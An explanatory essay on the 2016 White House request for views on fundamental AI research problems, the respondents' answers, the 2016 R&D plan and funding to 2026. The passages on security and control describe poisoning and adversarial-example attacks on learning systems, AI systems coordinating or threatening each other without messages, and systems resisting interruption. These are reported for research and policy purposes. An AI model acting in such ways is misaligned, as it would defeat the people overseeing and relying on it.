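# The 2016 White House question on fundamental problems in AI research, its answers, and where those problems stand in 2026

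## What did the White House ask in 2016, and what did people answer?

In June 2016 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the US president on science, asked the public for its views on artificial intelligence. It did so through a Request for Information (RFI), a government notice that invites comment on listed topics without committing the government to anything. OSTP published its *Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence* (2016) in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, on 27 June and accepted responses until 22 July. Respondents could choose which topics to address, but OSTP would not consider anything longer than 2,000 words. It wanted the answers partly to help it recommend directions for research. On 6 September, Felten and Lyons (2016), two OSTP officials, announced that OSTP had received 161 responses, which it released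 as a single file, *Request for Information on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). In October the administration published the National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan (the 2016 Plan), which set priorities for federally funded research.

*Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a response from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a Washington non-profit group, uses "artificial intelligence" (AI) to mean the engineering discipline of making machines intelligent. Machine learning is the part of AI that draws inferences from large sets of examples. Most of the excitement in 2016 was about deep learning, which is machine learning with neural networks of many layers. A neural network is a web of simple computing units, and training on data determines the numerical weights of the connections between them. Much of this work relied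 on supervised learning, in which people label the training examples with the right answer, such as whether a scan shows a tumour.

Earlier in 2016, AlphaGo, a deep learning program from Google's DeepMind, had beaten the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. AlphaGo was narrow AI, a system for one kind of task. DeepMind told OSTP that the program could not yet do anything except play Go. General AI, a system that works across many kinds of task, did not exist, and respondents disagreed about whether anyone should try to build it.

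### The wording of Topic 5

The notice in the Federal Register had eleven topics, including law, safety, the economy, research and training. The White House web form had nine. It omitted the topics on training data sets and "market shaping" (prizes and advance purchase commitments) and shortened the one on training. Responses therefore number the later topics differently, and "9" can mean data sets or miscellaneous remarks. Topic 5 had the same number and wording in both lists, as the Center for Democracy & Technology's copy of the shorter list confirms. In it, OSTP asked for the "most pressing, fundamental questions in AI research" that were "common to most or all scientific fields".

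That condition is ambiguous. It may refer to problems that arise wherever scientists use AI. A chemist and a radiologist, for example, both need to know when to trust a program's output. Or it may refer to problems that AI shares with other sciences, such as what intelligence is, which neuroscientists and psychologists also study. Nothing in the notice settles which meaning is intended. The choice affects funding, because the first kind of problem requires better methods and tools, while the second requires a science of minds, which might not produce any tools for a long time.

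Respondents read the question both ways. Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit group concerned with the risks of advanced technology, listed what AI needs to be robust in nearly any domain. The Center for Brains, Minds and Machines, a research centre at MIT, answered that nobody knew what intelligence was. Stefano Albrecht, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, changed the phrase, without saying so, to problems common to most or all *AI research*. That is a third question, though quite possibly the one many computer scientists thought they were answering.

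A few people used Topic 5 to raise their main worries. Ernie Feiteira of the insurer Liberty Mutual wrote about jobs and about keeping control of machines. Wilson Engel, who ran a company in Arizona, asked how humans and AIs could live in harmony as both evolve. Stephen Thaler of Imagination Engines told OSTP that government officials were bad at choosing research questions and should let AI choose them. He expected this to bypass the "buddy network" of academia and reward patent holders. He did not explain how AI would choose good questions when it could not yet pose them.

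Michael Covington, a retired AI researcher at the University of Georgia, had a more serious objection. He urged OSTP not to adopt a short list, because discoveries can't be ordered the way implementations can, and a list would steer money away from fundamental questions and towards gadgets. Yevgeniy Vorobeychik of Vanderbilt University made a similar case under another topic. Number theory once seemed remote from any use and later became a foundation of cryptography, so he thought it better to fund AI broadly and let researchers find the questions. Their defence of basic research is a good argument against funding only what is on a list, but a weaker one against asking researchers what they regard as unsolved.

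### Who answered, and what their answers can show

The respondents selected themselves and had less than four weeks to hear of the request and reply. Their answers are very uneven. The OSTP file contains essays by professors, a plea from a truck driver who feared unemployment, and an entry in the name of Master Yoda of the Jedi Order. Fewer than 161 people gave substantive answers, because the total includes duplicates and procedural requests. One student's comment appears twice, as does one from a member of the American College of Radiology. An employee of the chipmaker Nvidia wrote only to ask where to send documents, and a programmer who learned of the request two days before the deadline wrote only to ask for more time. For comparison, NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates computing research, lists 10,068 responses to the government's 2025 request about an AI Action Plan.

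A tally of how many people named each problem would therefore be weak evidence of what researchers in general believed. Even an accurate tally would be complicated by the overlap between Topic 5 and Topic 6, which concerned the most important research gaps. Several respondents gave one answer to both, and others divided their material between the two for no obvious reason. The file is still good evidence of which problems informed people could already describe in 2016, and what reasons they gave.

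Many also named the problem closest to their own work. David Colleen's company, SapientX, made conversational software, and he advised OSTP to move money into computational linguistics. Robert Zhang's company, CloudMinds, ran robots whose AI was on remote computers, and he thought the most critical challenge for every science was creating a standard way to connect AI services to devices. Victor Viser, who studied communication at Texas A&M University at Galveston, thought the fundamental question was how people and machines communicate. Specialists usually know best where their own subject is stuck, so these answers deserve more trust on the details of that subject than on what every field needs.

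Some organisations with a wider membership also responded. The Computing Community Consortium, which brings US computing researchers together to discuss long-range challenges, responded after co-sponsoring a workshop with OSTP on AI for social good (Wright, 2016, *The Future of AI*). The workshop covered urban computing, the environment, health and public welfare. The Center for Democracy & Technology wrote about bias, employment and training but did not address Topic 5.

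### Knowledge and common sense

Roger Schank, head of the education company Socratic Arts, had been making lists of this kind for decades: Schank and Owens (1987), in *Ten Problems in Artificial Intelligence*, had published one at Yale. In 2016 he gave OSTP five problems, all of which he thought the field had neglected in favour of hype:

- Knowledge representation, or how to store what a system knows in a form it can reason with. Schank thought serious work on this had stopped in the mid-1980s, when researchers turned to large, shallow collections of facts about words.
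- Models of goals and plans, including the usual ways in which plans go wrong and how to learn from them.
- A memory like a person's, which every experience changes.
- Programs that can hold up their end of a conversation.
- Reminding, by which he meant that a system in a new situation should recall relevant earlier ones and use them as a guide.

Schank's items belong together because, on his account, people understand a remark by working out what the speaker is trying to do, and they do that by recalling similar cases. A program that only matches words has no such cases to recall. He acknowledged that machine learning researchers might claim to index knowledge automatically already, but replied that they were talking about words, not building an ever richer model of the world.

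Tuna Oezer of the company System AI reached a similar conclusion, though he did not object to machine learning. He told OSTP that current technology was good at finding simple patterns, but that common sense reasoning remained unsolved and held back both language understanding and computer vision. He added that AI was good at answering questions and poor at asking them. This second point is perhaps the more interesting, because much of a scientist's work is deciding what to ask. Edward Lowry of Advanced Information Microstructures blamed the notations people use to write information down. His example was a count of the states that have a city of over a million people, which took 12 symbols in a language of 1982 and, he said, would take about 30 in the best languages of 2016. His complaint concerns programming languages in general, and he did not show that simpler ones would make a machine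 reason better.

The Center for Brains, Minds and Machines in effect replied to Schank in its answer to OSTP, though it did not name him. Critics say that game-playing programs are not intelligent because their solutions do not look clever. The centre answered that we understand intelligence only dimly and do not know how people play Go either. If so, it is hard to be confident that a system that learns from examples lacks a model of the world just because nobody built one in by hand.

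### From narrow systems to general ones

Andrew Olney of the University of Memphis answered OSTP with a single question, how best to create a general-purpose AI rather than the pattern-matching systems then making headlines in vision and speech. The details he gave under Topic 6 included switching flexibly between tasks, learning without labelled examples, and learning from a single trial. Learning from a single trial is an extreme case of sample efficiency, which is how few examples a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. Candace Sidner of Worcester Polytechnic Institute likewise thought robots should learn new tasks from brief instruction by a human partner rather than from large amounts of data.

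Albrecht named two obstacles. The first was scalability, meaning that methods that work on small problems fail on realistic ones. His example was an agent, a program that plans and acts by itself, which copes well only when it has few possible actions and few other agents around it. If each of *n* agents can choose among *k* actions, there are *kⁿ* combinations to consider. With five actions each, two agents produce 25 combinations and ten agents produce almost ten million. The second obstacle was integration. Researchers worked on vision, planning, learning and language separately, but a system for a complex task in the real world needs them together.

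GoodAI, a company in Prague that was trying to build general AI, thought the field lacked something more basic. JoEllen Lukavec Koester told OSTP on its behalf that researchers first needed a shared view of what intelligence is and how to measure it. They then needed a map of the skills a human-level system must have, followed by a design that can accumulate those skills and a curriculum for teaching them. Without this, she argued, progress depends on a lucky idea. The first step is the weak point, because researchers may never agree on a definition, and AlphaGo's makers built their system without waiting for one.

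Manuel Beltran, writing for Boeing, considered the benefits of narrow AI self-evident, but thought general AI had "dubious" benefits and ominous consequences. He thought the pressing question was whether it is ethical to pursue general AI at all, and he wanted the same scrutiny for emulation of the human brain and for implants that enhance it.

### Perception, data and the nature of intelligence

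Daniel Golden of Arterys, a company working in medicine, told OSTP that deep learning could already take in an image and return a classification or even a description, but could not easily combine different kinds of data. A doctor considers a patient's CT scan and questionnaire together, whereas an engineer had to loosely join several models, each suited to one kind of input. Golden also asked how to work out in advance which data to collect. A diagnosis often fails because nobody ordered the decisive blood test, and a system that could identify that test beforehand would save time and money. Oezer's remark about asking questions makes a similar point.

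Monica Lopez-Gonzalez of La Petite Noiseuse Productions also began with perception but used the term more broadly. She asked how people extract meaning from the mass of raw information that reaches their senses, such as when they interpret a photograph of a crime scene or hear sadness in a melody. She then argued that a creative algorithm must fail, because recombining what it has learned can only produce patterns that already exist. That argument would also rule out human creativity, since people, as she said herself, combine what they have learned too. She attributed the difference to consciousness and having a body, but did not show why either is necessary for making something new.

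The Center for Brains, Minds and Machines gave the fullest answer on the second reading of Topic 5. It wanted a large, publicly funded science of intelligence centred on the question "What is intelligence and how does it work?" Its submission to OSTP argued that, just as understanding the principles of physics had let people build machines that travel to other planets, understanding the principles of biological intelligence could let them build systems free of the brain's limits on power and size. The centre's political argument was that companies were developing AI behind closed doors and would leave the public with systems it understood poorly.

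Lopez-Gonzalez and the centre both assume that people must understand intelligence before they can engineer it. The history of technology gives this premise only mixed support. People built working steam engines before they had a theory of heat, and AI engineers have made a lot of progress since 2016 without the science that the centre called for. The political argument does not depend on this premise and has held up better.

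Gordon Irlam, who wrote for a charitable foundation, described how copying the brain's circuits in silicon could lead to human-level AI, and guessed that the research might take 15 to 25 years. He expected AI smarter than humans to threaten public well-being, so he advised OSTP to support such research outside medicine only if it could be sure that the benefits outweighed the risks.

### Security, testing and control

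Vorobeychik's answer concerned adversarial machine learning, the study of learning systems that someone is deliberately trying to mislead. He divided the attacks into two kinds. In an evasion attack, the attacker changes the input to a fixed system, as when a spammer rewords a message until the filter lets it through. In a poisoning attack, the attacker tampers with the training data, either to make the system worse in general or to create a weakness to exploit later. Most AI methods were designed on the assumption that nobody would try to defeat them, and he told OSTP that this might be one of the most significant emerging research problems.

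OpenAI gave evidence for the same concern, but under the topic of safety. Its response described adversarial examples, which are inputs with changes so slight that a person may not see them. A system could read an altered photograph of a stop sign as a yield sign, for example. An input that fools one system often fools others, so an attacker can train his own model, find inputs that fool it, and use them against a system he cannot access. OpenAI also complained that machine learning funders called this work security research, while security funders and journals called it machine learning.

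Attack is only one way for a system to fail, and several respondents asked how anyone could be sure that it works in ordinary use. Verification means showing, by proof or systematic checking, that a system meets a stated requirement. Oezer pointed out to OSTP that the existing techniques assumed a fixed program with little input, whereas AI software may change itself and depends on huge amounts of data. Terry Bollinger, who answered as a private individual, wanted systems that provably follow reasonable laws of behaviour even in the most unusual circumstances, and wrote under Topic 5 that simple testing would not be enough. (His other Topic 5 question was how to build genuinely creative machines, for which he expected to need ideas from biology.)

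Beltran wrote that one can find out to some degree what a learning system can do, but never prove that it cannot do something wrong. He proposed instead to test systems in many randomly varied situations, collect statistics, and license them as a state licenses drivers. He also wanted to pair the learning system with a small, fixed "kernel" that nobody could override and that engineers could test completely. This is sensible, since a simple program that does not learn is much easier to verify. But the kernel protects only against dangers its designers thought of, and Bollinger was asking about the unusual ones.

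Mallah's three requirements address that gap more directly. He asked for a measure of confidence as well as probability, an account of causes as well as correlations, and interpretability, which is research that explains a model's behaviour from its internal workings. The measure of confidence matters because a classifier trained only on chest X-rays will still return a probability for a photograph of a dog. That probability is worthless because the photograph is unlike anything in the training data, but the user can't tell this from the probability alone. This is a failure of generalisation, which means performing well on cases that differ from those seen in training.

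Andrew Critch of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley group that studies the safety of advanced AI, looked furthest ahead. He told OSTP that the most pressing problem was value alignment, the mathematical problem of ensuring good behaviour in a machine more intelligent than people. Surveys of experts gave median dates between 2040 and 2050 for the arrival of such machines, and he wanted work to begin at once because new research fields develop slowly. He also gave a technical reason to expect surprises. Unlike the agents of standard game theory, two AI systems could in theory coordinate with or threaten each other without exchanging a message, if each could simulate the other or prove theorems about its program.

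Bollinger and Oezer both dismissed the idea that current AI might take over, but they disagreed less with Critch and the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford than it may seem. Critch also considered public fear unwarranted in 2016, and he based his case on how long the research would take. The institute opposed regulation as premature in its answer on safety and control. Under Topic 6, it recommended research on specific problems, including how to stop a system from resisting interruption when interruption would reduce its reward, and how to infer what people want when they are not perfectly rational.

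### Machines that explain themselves

Two of the most relevant responses carried no topic number. Patrick Winston and Gerald Sussman of MIT hoped for a complete computational account of human intelligence. They believed that humans are distinguished by their ability to build complex symbolic descriptions of events, which lets them tell stories. They therefore told OSTP that nobody should deploy an autonomous agent whose actions could affect someone's welfare unless it can give a coherent story of its reasons. They added that other people must be able to challenge that story, as in a court, and that if it proves inadequate, engineers must be able to change the agent so that no similar story can justify a similar act.

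Winston and Sussman knew that deep learning did not fit the rule, since it offers only numerical weights without much symbolic meaning. They answered that people are in the same position. Nobody can justify perceiving a smell of gas, but anyone can explain that the smell made them fear an explosion and wake the other residents. A machine could do the same if engineers joined its statistical perception to a symbolic system that records which conclusions rest on which assumptions. However, a story can be coherent and still not be the reason for the action. Their design would avoid this problem because the recorded reasoning would itself produce the decision, but the problem remains in any system where a neural network makes the decision and something else composes the story.

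Other respondents denied that there was a mystery. Chris Niccolls, who wrote mainly about driverless cars, called the contents of an AI "mind" completely transparent and open to audit. Deborah Johnson of the University of Virginia and Mario Verdicchio of the University of Bergamo argued more carefully that unpredictability depends partly on the observer, because someone who knew enough about a program and its surroundings could in principle predict what it would do. Both claims are true in a sense, since anyone with a neural network's file can read every weight and rerun the network. But this predicts its behavior only one input at a time. It doesn't explain why the network behaves as it does or show which inputs it will get wrong.

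Enrique Garcia Moreno-Esteva, an education researcher at the University of Helsinki, wrote to OSTP that Google's program evidently played Go well, "but why?" He hoped for technology that could prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that was still unproved in 2016, and also give a reasonable explanation of the proof. Until then, he would not feel comfortable in a driverless car. He admitted that he was willing to board aeroplanes that practically fly themselves, though he could not quite say why.

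## How did the 2016 plan frame long-term basic research?

OSTP's request contributed to a research plan that the government had already commissioned. On 15 June 2016, twelve days before the request appeared in the Federal Register, a White House subcommittee told NITRD to write a strategy for federally funded AI research. NITRD gave the job to a task force of officials from science, health, defence and intelligence agencies. The National Science and Technology Council (2016), which coordinates science policy across the government, published the plan in October as *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan*.

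The 2016 Plan has seven strategies. Strategy 1, on long-term investment in AI research, is the nearest thing to an official answer to Topic 5. The task force described its priorities as needs common to the branches of AI, from perception to robotics, which is close to the way Albrecht had read the question. The council also released a companion report on policy, *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. (The Center for Democracy & Technology had given its response the same title.)

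### The case for public money

The argument for federal funding is an old one in economics. A company that does basic research pays the whole cost, but its competitors and everyone else can use the findings. Suppose a project costs $10 million and would be worth $30 million to the country, of which the company could keep $8 million. The company will sensibly refuse, and the country will miss a net gain of $20 million. The task force listed as an assumption, without arguing for it, that industry would underinvest in some important areas of AI and that the government should therefore pay for work with no clear near-term profit.

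In the companion report, officials cited economic studies suggesting that spending on research and development was between a quarter and a half of the level that would be best for growth. Those studies covered research in general, so they can't show how large the shortfall was in AI, where companies were already investing heavily. Federal agencies spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified AI-related research and development in 2015, and officials expected about $1.2 billion for 2016. President Obama told an interviewer that spending on the scale of the space programme would come to $80 billion a year, as the economists Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2016) noted in *What to Learn from US Govt Strategy on AI*.

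Funding long-term research also required patience, because the task force expected results to take 5 years, 10 years or more. Its examples were the World Wide Web and deep learning, both of which had foundations in the 1960s and needed over 30 years of further work. Researchers who spoke to the White House wanted steady funding because enthusiasm for AI had collapsed before, in a period known as the "AI winter". Deep learning shows that a line of research can be worth supporting through decades of disappointment, but nobody lists the lines that never succeeded, so this one success can't show that most neglected lines deserve support.

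The companion report defines basic research as research done solely to add to scientific knowledge, while the task force also counted research with a use in mind. This broader definition covers a lot of AI research, including game theory work, funded by the National Science Foundation (NSF), that led to a program for planning security at Los Angeles airport. The program randomises patrols so that an attacker cannot predict them, while giving more weight to more valuable targets. But the broader definition weakens the economic argument, since a company is more likely to pay for research when it expects a product to result.

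### Three waves of AI

The task force set its agenda within a short history of AI. In the first wave, which was strongest in the 1980s, engineers asked experts what they knew and wrote it down as if-then rules. The resulting programs could reason about a narrow subject but could not learn or deal with uncertainty. In the second wave, from the 2000s onwards, engineers used statistical methods to learn from data. These methods produced speech recognition, machine translation and spam filters, but image recognition still relied on supervised learning, and most vision systems had trouble with scenes containing overlapping objects. A possible third wave would bring systems that explain their outputs, show how reliable they are, accept correction, and work across many kinds of task.

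The history is a little too tidy, since a computer first beat the world chess champion in 1997, between the first two waves, and the task force itself listed that win as a milestone. A more serious problem is that the third wave combines general ability with the ability to explain itself, and a system could have either without the other. The task force hoped that AI systems would build explanatory models of the world, which would help them learn quickly and perhaps give them "understanding", and that more general abilities would follow. On this view, systems would become easier to understand as they became more capable. The 2016 Plan offers no evidence that progress on one goal would bring progress on the other.

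### The nine lines of Strategy 1

Knowledge discovery from data, the first of nine research lines, begins with the problem of checking whether the data are true. People cannot check a very large data set by hand, so the task force wanted better ways to find errors and inconsistencies automatically. It also wanted methods that combine different kinds of data, as Golden had asked for in medicine, that handle rare events, and that learn from little data when no more is available. Finally, it wanted ways to give learning systems knowledge that people already have, such as the law of gravity or social norms, which Schank thought was close to the whole problem.

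Perception systems still had difficulty recognising objects in cluttered or changing scenes. The task force asked for sensors with longer range and finer resolution, and for software that could merge their signals and predict what would happen next. It also wanted a way to carry uncertainty through the whole process. If a car's camera system assigns a 90% probability that a shape is a cyclist, the steering software needs to account for the other 10%. Mallah similarly asked for a measure of confidence.

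The line on theoretical capabilities and limits deals most directly with understanding. The task force wrote that the field had no unified theory of why machine learning often works well in practice. Garcia Moreno-Esteva had asked nearly the same thing about Google's Go program. The task force also wanted to know which classes of problem AI algorithms could solve at all, and asked researchers to study this in the context of existing hardware. That confuses two questions. Better hardware can help an algorithm solve a problem in a reasonable time, but whether any algorithm can solve it at all is a matter of mathematics. The task force's example was of a practical limit rather than a theoretical one, since it said that neural networks could solve only very simple problems until parallel computing arrived.

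Under general-purpose AI, the unsolved problem was how to transfer knowledge from one domain to another. Watson, the IBM program that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, was as narrow as AlphaGo. The task force believed that most AI researchers thought general AI was still decades away. The companion report lists three ways in which researchers thought it might arrive:

- Narrow systems gradually take on broader and less structured tasks, until one robot can do all the routine cleaning in a house.
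- Someone finds a single method that does the work of several existing ones.
- Researchers solve a specific problem such as transfer learning, so that a system trained to translate English into Spanish learns to translate Chinese into French much more quickly.

The government endorsed this research, which Olney and GoodAI had wanted. According to Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, officials still concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligent AI should have little impact on current policy. Strategy 1 does not address Beltran's question of whether it is ethical to pursue general AI at all.

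Albrecht's concern about large numbers of agents appears under scalable multi-system AI. One central planner can coordinate a team of machines, but the team is stuck if the planner fails or the connection to it breaks. A team whose machines share the planning can survive such a failure, but the task force noted that distributed methods were harder to design and often less efficient. The methods also had to adapt in real time and include people in the team.

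Human-like AI covers two problems. The first is making systems explain themselves in ways people can understand, which Winston and Sussman had wanted as a condition of using them. The second is making systems learn as people do, from a few examples, a hint or a demonstration. A Go master has played a few thousand games, but AlphaGo needed as many for its training as a person could play in hundreds of years.

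The line on robots covers how they could generalise their skills, assess their own performance, learn movements from human teachers, cross rough ground and handle varied objects. The two remaining lines concern hardware. To make AI run faster, the task force wanted chips better suited to it than graphics processors, including "neuromorphic" ones loosely inspired by the brain. It also wanted systems that could select which data to store as the data arrived. AI could in turn improve hardware by helping supercomputers use less energy, recover from faults without human help, and move less data between processors and memory.

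Many of these problems also appear in the public responses, but the overlap does not prove that the responses had any influence. The task force listed OSTP's request as one of several sources, along with federal agencies, public meetings, data on agencies' spending and published research. Strategy 1 does not credit any of its lines to a response, and the task force and the respondents were both describing problems that AI researchers already knew about. Officials did cite the responses in the companion report, but on regulation and on diversity in the AI workforce. Elsewhere in the 2016 Plan, Strategy 4 covers the respondents' concerns about security and control, and Strategy 2, on collaboration between people and machines, includes Schank's problem of working out what the other person in a conversation wants.

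### The error rates in the cancer example

To show what fundamental research could achieve, the task force described a 2016 contest in which programs looked for breast cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes. It gave figures of 7.5% for the best program, 3.5% for a pathologist, and 0.5% for the two combined, but incorrectly called them error rates.

The winners, Wang, Khosla and colleagues, described their method in *Deep Learning for Identifying Metastatic Breast Cancer* (2016). They cut images of the slides into millions of small patches, trained a 27-layer neural network to separate cancerous patches from normal ones, and used its answers to map each slide. A second program used 28 features of the map, such as how much of the tissue was tumour, to calculate one probability of cancer for the whole slide.

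The organisers scored these probabilities on 130 test slides by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). The curve plots the share of cancerous slides caught against the share of healthy slides flagged by mistake, at every possible cut-off for calling a slide cancerous. The AUC equals the chance that a randomly chosen cancerous slide gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, with ties counting as half. A perfect ranking has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives about 0.5.

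| | AUC | 1 − AUC | "Error rate" in the 2016 Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 0.925 | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| Pathologist | 0.9664 | 3.4% | 3.5% |
| Both combined | 0.9948 | 0.5% | 0.5% |

The task force's figures are therefore 1 minus the AUC, with a small discrepancy for the pathologist. Wang and colleagues had already made this mistake when they called the pathologist's 3.4% and the combined 0.52% error rates. The figures measure how often a healthy slide is rated more likely to be cancerous than a slide that does contain cancer. An error rate is the share of slides that a program or a person gets wrong, and it depends on the cut-off for calling a slide cancerous.

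The error rate can be much lower or higher than 1 minus the AUC. Suppose a program scores ten cancerous and ten healthy slides, which makes 100 possible pairs. It ranks nine of the cancerous slides above all the healthy ones, and the tenth below them all. Ten pairs are in the wrong order, so 1 minus the AUC is 10%. If the program flags the top nine slides as cancerous, it gets one slide in twenty wrong, an error rate of 5%. If it flags only the top five, it misses five cancers and the error rate is 25%, although the AUC is the same.

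The main finding still holds after this correction. Combining the two sets of judgements improved the ranking a lot, which Wang and colleagues attributed to the program and the pathologist making different mistakes. But the "85 percent reduction" in error is a reduction in wrongly ordered pairs, and it comes from one pathologist and slides from two Dutch hospitals. The paper does not explain how the team combined the scores. In 2016 the program alone was still worse than the pathologist, but that soon changed. *A Robust and Effective Approach Towards Accurate Metastasis Detection and pN-stage Classification* (2018) lists AUCs from 0.967 to 0.994 for programs working alone on the same test.

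### Did industry underinvest?

The pathology work began with public support from the National Institutes of Health, but companies soon took it up. Two members of the winning team co-founded PathAI, and by 2018 another company, Lunit, had one of the best results on the test. The American Action Forum, a centre-right policy group, thought the White House had paid too little attention to this kind of shift from universities to the market.

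In *What's Missing From the White House's Reports on AI?* (2016), the American Action Forum pointed out that complaints about too little basic research went back decades. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, had made the same complaint in 1983. The group said the field had relied on federal money because few of its products sold. By 2016, however, Google, Facebook, Microsoft and IBM were investing heavily, computing was much cheaper, and Google was giving away machine learning tools. The group compared this with semiconductors in the 1950s and wanted the government to help entrepreneurs bring AI to market.

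Much of this has proved right. Companies paid for AlphaGo and for the large language models behind most of the progress since. By 2026 the government was often testing what companies had built. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) lists federal evaluations of Chinese models. But the task force was wrong to include general AI among the areas that industry was unlikely to address. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb noted in 2016 that the task force never separated the topics companies would fund from those that needed public money, perhaps because nobody could predict which were which.

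But the American Action Forum was mainly describing investment in applications, and a decades-old complaint can still be true. The Forum itself said that federal money had kept the field going when there was little to sell. The economic argument implies that companies will spend too little on knowledge whose benefits they cannot keep, not that they will fund no basic research. Whoever builds general AI first could make enormous profits, whereas a theory of why machine learning works would help every competitor who read it. The argument for public money is therefore stronger for Strategy 1's questions about understanding than for many of its questions about capability.

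A company that keeps its findings secret can keep more of the benefit, so it has more reason to pay for basic research, but nobody else can build on the results. Officials recognized part of this problem in the 2016 companion report, where they warned that competition might make commercial labs more secretive and their progress harder to monitor.

### Later plans and the money in 2026

In 2018, the first Trump administration asked the public to comment on the 2016 Plan. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a society of over 3,000 members, called the plan a significant document and, in its comment on Strategy 1, credited past investment with substantial advances (AAAI, 2018). The administration's update, *The National Artificial Intelligence R&D Strategic Plan* (2019), kept all nine research lines. It also kept the seven strategies and added an eighth on partnerships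 with the private sector, according to Healthcare IT News' *White House emphasizes AI in updated R & D strategy*. The Biden administration's 2023 update put more emphasis on "trustworthy AI", as the company Boast AI noted at the time.

In April 2025 the second Trump administration asked how to rewrite the 2023 version so that the United States would be the "unrivaled world leader" in AI. NITRD accepted comments for a month and said the new plan would cover the next three to five years. That is shorter than the decades deep learning needed, although a short plan can still fund long-term research. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, wanted a more practical focus. Its *Comments to OSTP and NITRD* (2025) recommended research that links the technical design of AI systems to how well they perform.

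In July 2025, before the new research plan came out, the White House published a broader AI Action Plan. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), a copy of the text in an AI policy archive, says that the research plan should prioritise theoretical, computational and experimental work that could lead to new kinds of AI. A separate passage says that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood" and proposes a programme on interpretability, control and robustness, led by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency. The 2016 task force had hoped that general ability and explanation would arrive together, but by 2025 officials treated them as separate problems. They wanted explanations mainly because unpredictable systems are hard to use in defence and other settings where lives are at stake.

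OSTP does not appear to have published the research plan. *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* (Stan, 2026) reported on 20 August that OSTP still owed an AI plan, presumably this one. In early December, the plan was not among the ten latest items on OSTP's White House web page, which went back to May. The Wilson Center found progress on most of the AI Action Plan's 103 recommendations by late August, but mainly as guidance, programmes and requests for information. A more tangible result is a national resource that has given more than 600 research teams access to computing, data and other tools for AI.

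AI has remained a priority while the overall research budget has come under pressure. AI and quantum computing topped the White House's research priorities for fiscal year 2027, according to Axios' *AI and quantum lead White House research priorities* (2025), and MeriTalk reported that the priorities memo covered AI architecture, efficiency, interpretability and security. In July 2026 the administration pledged $5 billion for AI in science. The money will come from NSF, NASA and other agencies, and total federal research funding is set to fall in 2027, Kovac reported in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (2026). Members of Congress questioned OSTP's director, Michael Kratsios, about nearly $1 billion in delayed NSF grants.

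The $1.1 billion for 2015 was one year's spending on AI-related research and development. The new $5 billion is a pledge, and much of it is for using AI in other sciences, which may produce important discoveries without explaining how the AI works. The two figures therefore don't show that funding for basic AI research has more than quadrupled.

A proposed rule would also have political appointees, instead of expert reviewers, decide which proposals receive federal grants. Thousands of scientists have objected, while Kratsios told Congress that the change was necessary because fewer proposals aimed at groundbreaking ideas, as Kovac reported. He may be right that reviewers are too cautious, but appointees usually leave with the president who chose them, so they have little reason to favour research that might take 30 years to produce useful results.

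## Can machines now perceive, learn, reason and generalise as was hoped in 2016?

AI systems now have most of the abilities that respondents found missing in 2016, but progress has been uneven. It has been fastest where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics. It has been slower in reducing the amount of data needed for training and in enabling systems to keep learning afterwards, both of which also concerned respondents.

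### Perception

In 2016, engineers who wanted a machine to read a CT scan alongside a questionnaire, as Golden's doctor did, usually had to join models built for different kinds of input. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) introduced the transformer, a type of neural network that removed much of this difficulty. A transformer works on a sequence of vectors (lists of numbers), which can represent almost anything. Software can cut text into tokens (words or pieces of words), an image into small square patches and a recording into short slices of sound, then turn each piece into a vector of the same length. At each layer, the network calculates how relevant the pieces are to one another and mixes their information accordingly, so the vector for the word "shadow" in a question can take in information from the patch of the scan that contains one. OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in 2024,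 handled text, images and sound in one network.

A model that accepts pictures may still see them badly. *Vision language models are blind* (Rahmanzadehgervi et al., 2024) tested four leading models on questions that people find trivial, such as whether two circles overlap or how many times two lines cross. The models averaged about 58%. They are now obsolete, so the score is weak evidence about current models, but one plausible cause of the weakness could affect newer models too. Models learn much of what they know about images from captions, and a caption for a crowded kitchen rarely mentions the cup half hidden behind the kettle. The 2016 task force also cited clutter as a problem. Robots face a further difficulty, because a picture doesn't show how heavy the cup is or whether it will slip.

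### Learning from few examples

Pretraining, the first and largest stage in building a language model, needs no human labels because the model predicts the next token in ordinary text, which already contains the right answer. If the model gives the correct token a probability *p*, its error is −ln *p*, which is about 1.39 when *p* is 25% and 0.69 when *p* is 50%. Training repeatedly makes small adjustments to the weights to reduce this error. To predict the next word of a chemistry textbook well, a model has to learn some chemistry.

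Pretraining also produced something close to the single-trial learning Olney had wanted. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown et al., 2020) showed that OpenAI's GPT-3 could often do a task after seeing a few examples in its prompt, the text a user gives it. In one test, the prompt gave a single example of a word defined and used in a sentence, then defined an invented word and asked for a sentence that used it. GPT-3 did this with no change to its weights.

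One objection is that GPT-3 was trained on a great many definitions followed by sentences, so the prompt only indicated which familiar task to do. That is probably right for many tasks, but people also learn a new card game quickly because they have played others. The more important objection is that learning quickly from a prompt is not sample efficiency in training, because it comes after an enormous amount of slow learning.

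The difference is easy to calculate. Warstadt and colleagues (2023), in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*, put the number of words a child hears by the age of 13 at no more than about 100 million. Alibaba's Qwen team trained its 2025 model on 36 trillion tokens, according to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). At roughly three quarters of a word per token, that is 27 trillion words:

27 trillion ÷ 100 million = 270,000

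The model therefore trained on about 270,000 times as many words as the child heard. At the same pace, the child would need 3.5 million years to hear that many.

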